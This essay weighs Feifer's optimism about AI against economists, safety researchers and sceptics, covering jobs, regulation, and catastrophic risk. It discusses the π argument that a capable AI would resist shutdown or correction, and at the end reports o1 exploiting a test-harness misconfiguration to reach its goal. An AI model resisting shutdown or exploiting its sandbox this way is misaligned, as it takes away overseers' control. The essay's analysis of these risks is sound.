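Experienced workers may not all do well either. Feifer told Angel that people had predicted the end of travel agents since the internet began, "but here they still are". However, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 74,000 of them in 2014, down from about 124,000 in 2000. In January 2026 Fortune reported on research by Anthropic suggesting that AI may now leave travel agents and data entry workers with simpler jobs and no higher-level task to move up to. Feifer gave TriNet a more hopeful example.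 AppFolio, which makes software for property managers, found that its users hated data entry and loved dealing with residents, so AI could give them more time with residents. A data entry clerk, unlike a property manager, has no other part of the job to turn to.

### The microwave, and advice for business owners

In 2023 Feifer compared AI to a microwave oven, an amazing machine that nobody uses to cook a gourmet meal. He used the comparison again in 2026, telling Paychex that people were "functionally putting everything in the microwave" and would learn over time what belonged there.

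This is a sensible description of how people adopt new tools, but it is now a poor guide to what AI can do, because AI's abilities, unlike a microwave's, have changed since 2023. AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In 2026 Feifer's own publication, Entrepreneur, ran a story on young founders whose agents "code, text, and manage their business around the clock", some of whom worried about losing control.

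His other phrase from 2026, "normal technology", also appears in the title of a paper by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, though Feifer didn't mention it. According to the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of a talk on the paper, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan believes that even transformative effects will unfold slowly, and he separates the invention of AI methods from their adoption. Feifer's evidence for slow adoption is a company called Fetch, whose founder couldn't get the staff to use AI because they were too busy with their jobs. The founder then gave everyone four days away from normal work to experiment, and Feifer says the result was "absolutely transformative". If four days can make that much difference, busy schedules may not hold adoption back for long.

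Feifer advises business owners not to rush into AI. He told TriNet that a firm without the time to try AI in 2023 wouldn't be left behind, and in 2026 he still saw no need for "a crazy race". He suggests starting with what customers or employees already complain about, and only then asking whether AI can fix it. Gene Marks, who interviewed him for Paychex, gave the example of a window and door seller whose sales staff hated the paperwork. The company spent $10,000 on an app that listens to showroom conversations and drafts the quotes. The staff still approve each quote, and the owner estimates that the app saves hundreds of hours a year.

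Feifer also told Marks about a woman on a plane who had replaced her social media manager with AI. She had said the manager wasn't very good, so he wondered whether she had got rid of a role or just an underperforming employee. The distinction makes little difference to her, but it matters a great deal to the next person who hopes to become a social media manager.

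## Expert warnings, regulation and catastrophic risk

Feifer has said far less about catastrophic risk than about jobs. Angel told him that people who had built AI were now warning about it, and named Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. Hinton has publicly warned, among other things, that AI could become more intelligent than people and take control from them. Angel mentioned only "economic implications as well as other issues", and Feifer didn't ask what the other issues were.

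He replied that "AI is here" and that people spend too much time debating whether something should happen when it already has. If American politicians paused it, he said, they would only "let China define what AI does", and he expected China to use it to build the world's most sophisticated surveillance system. He also saw no reason to trust Congress, whose members he described as "300-year-old men who can barely explain the basics of the internet", and asked, "Why are they smarter than Sam Altman?"

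Feifer doesn't oppose all rules. He told Angel that nobody should have free rein and that a requirement to label whatever AI produces "sounds smart to me". But he called it foolish to treat regulation as a solution in itself. He told TriNet that the rules on financial services are "there for a reason", and that the legal profession should be conservative with AI because people's lives and businesses are at stake. By that principle, a technology that might endanger everyone calls for even more caution.

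### A pause, Congress and China

Feifer talks about AI as a single thing that has already arrived. But the best-known call for a pause, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It didn't ask anyone to withdraw ChatGPT. Developers could still decide whether and how to build GPT-4's successors. When Angel said the idea of a pause had come from experts and not from the government, Feifer answered that the pause "doesn't exist". He was right that no laboratory had stopped, but that doesn't tell us whether they should have.

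Altman is also an awkward person to set against Congress, because lawmakers who deferred to his knowledge of the technology would have been deferring to someone who wanted it regulated. In May 2023 he asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency to license the most capable models. Two weeks later he signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

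Feifer's point about China is stronger. He told TriNet that a law against AI development would stop it only in America. A country that stops alone gives up the benefits of AI and remains exposed to whatever other countries build. Fortune (2026) reported in January that advocates of deregulation still tend to argue this way, and that some Chinese models were matching or surpassing Western ones in specific reasoning tasks.

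But this argument only counts against stopping alone, not against an agreement that binds both countries. It also assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it, which people worried about catastrophic risk doubt. China does regulate AI, and since September 2025 it has required labels on AI-generated content, the one rule Feifer suggested. In November 2026, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay doesn't commit China to slowing down, but it makes it harder to assume that China's leaders would refuse to discuss limits.

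### Baptists and bootleggers

When Angel said AI experts were calling for regulation, Feifer objected to treating them as one group. He said the experts who warn about AI are "a small number of people in the broader AI community" with many agendas, some good and some bad. He argued that the press and Congress like a contrarian insider and give that person more attention than the rest of the industry. He compared the warnings to Wertham's testimony against comic books.

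He then explained the idea of "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists supported Prohibition because they believed drink was ruining society, while bootleggers supported it because they sold drink illegally. He sees two kinds of bootlegger in the AI debate: large companies that may want rules small rivals can't afford to follow, and people who make money by frightening the public. His example of the second kind was Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, who appeared in *The Social Dilemma*. Feifer gave no figures to support this, and the centre is a nonprofit.

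The economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983 to explain why some regulations win political support. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, not national Prohibition. The theory doesn't show that such regulations are bad, because a rule can enrich bootleggers and still protect the public.

Feifer is right that the people issuing warnings have mixed motives. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, describes deeply divided factions among them, some motivated by potential business revenue. His claim about numbers is weaker, because the worry isn't confined to a few contrarians. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, only about 15% of those invited. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least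 a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, though nobody has a proven method for making such estimates.

The theory also counts against Feifer's trust in Altman, because the head of a leading AI company who asks for licences is the sort of bootlegger Feifer describes. Hinton fits the description less well because he gave up a job at Google. Optimists have interests too. Feifer sells talks on adaptability, and the podcast episode in which he criticised people who profit from fear carried advertisements for Angel's book, *The Wolf Is at the Door*, "presented by Entrepreneur". People's motives are a good reason to check what they say, but they don't show whether it is true.

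### Andreessen, Anslow and Thierer

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the firm's site, a16z, in June 2023. Shin (2023) reported in Fortune that he wrote it because he thought a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. Much of it matches Feifer's case, including the lump of labour fallacy and the Baptists and bootleggers. Andreessen also makes an argument that Feifer leaves out, calling the idea that AI will decide to kill people a "category error". He argues that animals have motives because evolution made them compete to survive, while AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and will no more come alive than a toaster will.

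An AI doesn't have to be alive to resist its operators, though. An essay from The Roots of Progress sets out the usual argument with an imaginary system whose only goal is to calculate π. If the system is capable enough to foresee that it will fail if someone shuts it down, interferes with it or gives it a different number to calculate, it has a reason to prevent all three, even without fearing death. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that asking whether a computer can think is like asking whether a submarine can swim. *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* adds that even if you proved a submarine doesn't swim, it could still fire a nuclear weapon at you. The π example shows only that a consistent planner would have a reason to resist. Researchers have to test whether real systems behave like consistent planners.

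Andreessen's better objection is that the people issuing warnings don't say what would prove them wrong or how anyone would know that danger was close. Pessimists Archive, the newsletter that Louis Anslow continues, similarly complains that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known predictors of AI catastrophe, will never name a date after which he would admit he was wrong. A prediction of doom with no date is hard to refute, but researchers now look for warning signs, such as systems that work around restrictions or hide what they are doing.

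The most relevant historical case, also from Anslow's newsletter, is Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. He warned in 1949 that "the machines will do what we ask them to do", which might not be what we ought to ask. By late 1959 he was arguing that a machine could not be both completely obedient and completely intelligent. Pessimists Archive presents him as the original AI doomer and observes that his prophecies didn't come true. But his warning about machines gaining dominance was conditional. He said the danger would come nearer as machines became more capable, and the machines of 1959 were extremely limited.

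The newsletter quotes Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher, who replied to Wiener that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Samuel had written a draughts program that learned from experience and came to play better than he did.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, focuses mainly on what governments should do. In a 2013 article on "technopanics", he argued that people inflate threats from new technology, partly out of nostalgia and partly because bad news sells, and that societies usually do better by building resilience than by banning things in advance. He favours "permissionless innovation", or letting people try new technologies unless someone can show serious harm. But he allows for precaution when the harm would be immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. This exception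 doesn't settle the dispute about AI, because people disagree about whether AI could cause that kind of harm.

These allies share one historical argument and draw on each other, so their agreement doesn't make it stronger. Andreessen cites Pessimists Archive for the history, Feifer, speaking to TriNet, cited Andreessen on how technology spreads, and Andreessen's firm published the excerpt from Feifer's book.

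### Adaptation without survivors

The fears Feifer collects are mostly about what a technology would do to its users, such as novels corrupting readers or radio addicting children. A family that disliked radio could switch it off. But the fear of an AI catastrophe is about what a very capable system might do, including to people who have never used it.

Discussing the Black Death at TriNet, Feifer granted that nobody would choose to let 60% of Europe die for the sake of the employment contract. "But it happened," he said, and "that is the moment that we're in with AI". The plague had already come, so its survivors could only decide what to do next, whereas the AI catastrophe that worries people hasn't happened. Medieval Europeans also tried to keep later plagues out. In 1377 the port of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, made travellers from infected places wait 30 days before entering, in one of the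 earliest quarantines.

In 2026, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, repeated the case for American adaptability. It also criticised the investor Matt Shumer for opening an essay about AI with a pandemic that killed millions, which is roughly how Feifer opened his talk for TriNet.

Adaptation also requires survivors and time. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity hasn't drawn one yet because "we have just been lucky", not because it has been careful.

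He illustrates this with nuclear weapons, which turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Knowledge of the method would leak despite a ban on the research, and governments could hardly confiscate all glass. Some people would use the bomb, and even in the optimistic version, cities are abandoned and people live in a police state. Physics prevented this outcome, and human adaptability played no part.

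Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that technology will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless societies become much better at preventing dangerous acts and cooperating globally. He defines devastation as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. By some estimates, the Black Death met the first criterion. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. One commenter in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an online discussion of the paper, objected that its metaphor of drawing inventions from an urn makes disaster look inevitable if people keep inventing, but added that Bostrom doesn't say this. His remedies, which include far more surveillance, would also be dangerous in the wrong hands.

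The urn exposes a flaw in any archive of past panics. It can't include one that ended in extinction, because nobody would have survived to record it. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) makes the general point about planets. If random disasters sterilise planets at an average rate of one every *τ* years, the chance that a planet survives for *t* years is e^(−*t*/*τ*). However small that chance is, anyone who asks how often such disasters happen must be living on a planet that survived, so survival alone can't show that they are rare.

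They avoided the problem for natural disasters by considering when planets formed. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before destruction became likely. Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, so *τ* is probably more than 1.1 billion years, at 99.9% confidence. But the calculation doesn't cover disasters that become possible only after people develop certain technologies, so a planet's long survival offers no reassurance about those.

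The historical record is still some evidence that most new technologies are survivable. No invention has killed a fifth of humanity, and if one had, plenty of people would have been left to write about it. The record is much weaker evidence about a technology that its developers hope will exceed human abilities in almost everything.

### The case for slow and manageable change

The best reply on Feifer's side is that alarmed people always say this time is different. Anslow's newsletter notes that Wiener said it about Samuel Butler, who had predicted the rule of machines in the 1860s. Anyone who believed every such claim would have been wrong repeatedly, though rejecting all of them would eventually be a mistake too. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for many years, gives the example of the Wright brothers. Many people had wrongly thought they could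 fly, but anyone who bet against the Wrights because of that record, instead of looking at the engineering, would have lost.

Narayanan and his co-author, Sayash Kapoor, do look at how the technology works, which is why their case is stronger than Feifer's. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that many steps separate an increase in AI's abilities from its effects on society. Companies must turn models into products, people must learn to use them, and institutions must reorganise. They argue that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which gives society many chances to intervene. They also think people can control AI without first ensuring that it shares human values, and that controlling it this way "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

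They add that "normal" doesn't mean harmless or predictable, and compare AI to electricity. Their view on regulation is close to Feifer's in one respect. They think laws written now to prevent catastrophe from more advanced AI would target the wrong things, according to Jotwell, where legal scholars review one another's work.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes nearly every step. The research group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years. It argues that the boldest users, not the most careful, set the pace of adoption, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. More importantly, an AI laboratory can use its own models to build better ones without waiting for hospitals or government departments to adopt them. If the danger arises inside the laboratory, slow adoption elsewhere gives little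 protection. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so AI can't overcome them by improving its own design.

Past leaps in AI ability don't settle whether people will have time to adapt. *The Problem*, an essay on the case for catastrophic risk, points out that AI went in a single year from never winning a match against the weakest professional Go players to never losing one against the strongest. That left Go players very little time to adapt. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can play itself millions of times at no risk. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because mistakes on the road can kill people.

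Gradual change wouldn't make AI safe. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor for inferring that AI is like past technologies from the claim that its effects arrive gradually. She also wants the West to keep control of AI, so one can reject Feifer's comparison to past technology panics and still share his worry about China.

### Evidence from a safety test

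OpenAI's September 2024 system card, or safety report, for its model o1 describes a small, real case that bears on the π argument. Before the release, testers gave the model hacking challenges in which it had to break into a target computer and read hidden text. One target failed to start because of a bug. The model scanned the network, found that a misconfiguration let it control the software running the test, and started a new copy of the target with a command that displayed the text.

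OpenAI called the behaviour benign and compared it to ordinary troubleshooting, but added that it had key elements of power seeking, because the model gathered more resources when it couldn't reach its goal by the intended route. This was far from a catastrophe, and o1 wasn't resisting its operators, but it did find an unplanned way round an obstacle, as one would expect from the π argument. It did so before any customer was involved, so Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between development and deployment may be hard to maintain. However, o1 was able to do this because people had made a mistake in setting up the test, and people can correct such a mistake without changing the model. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this kind of outside limit.
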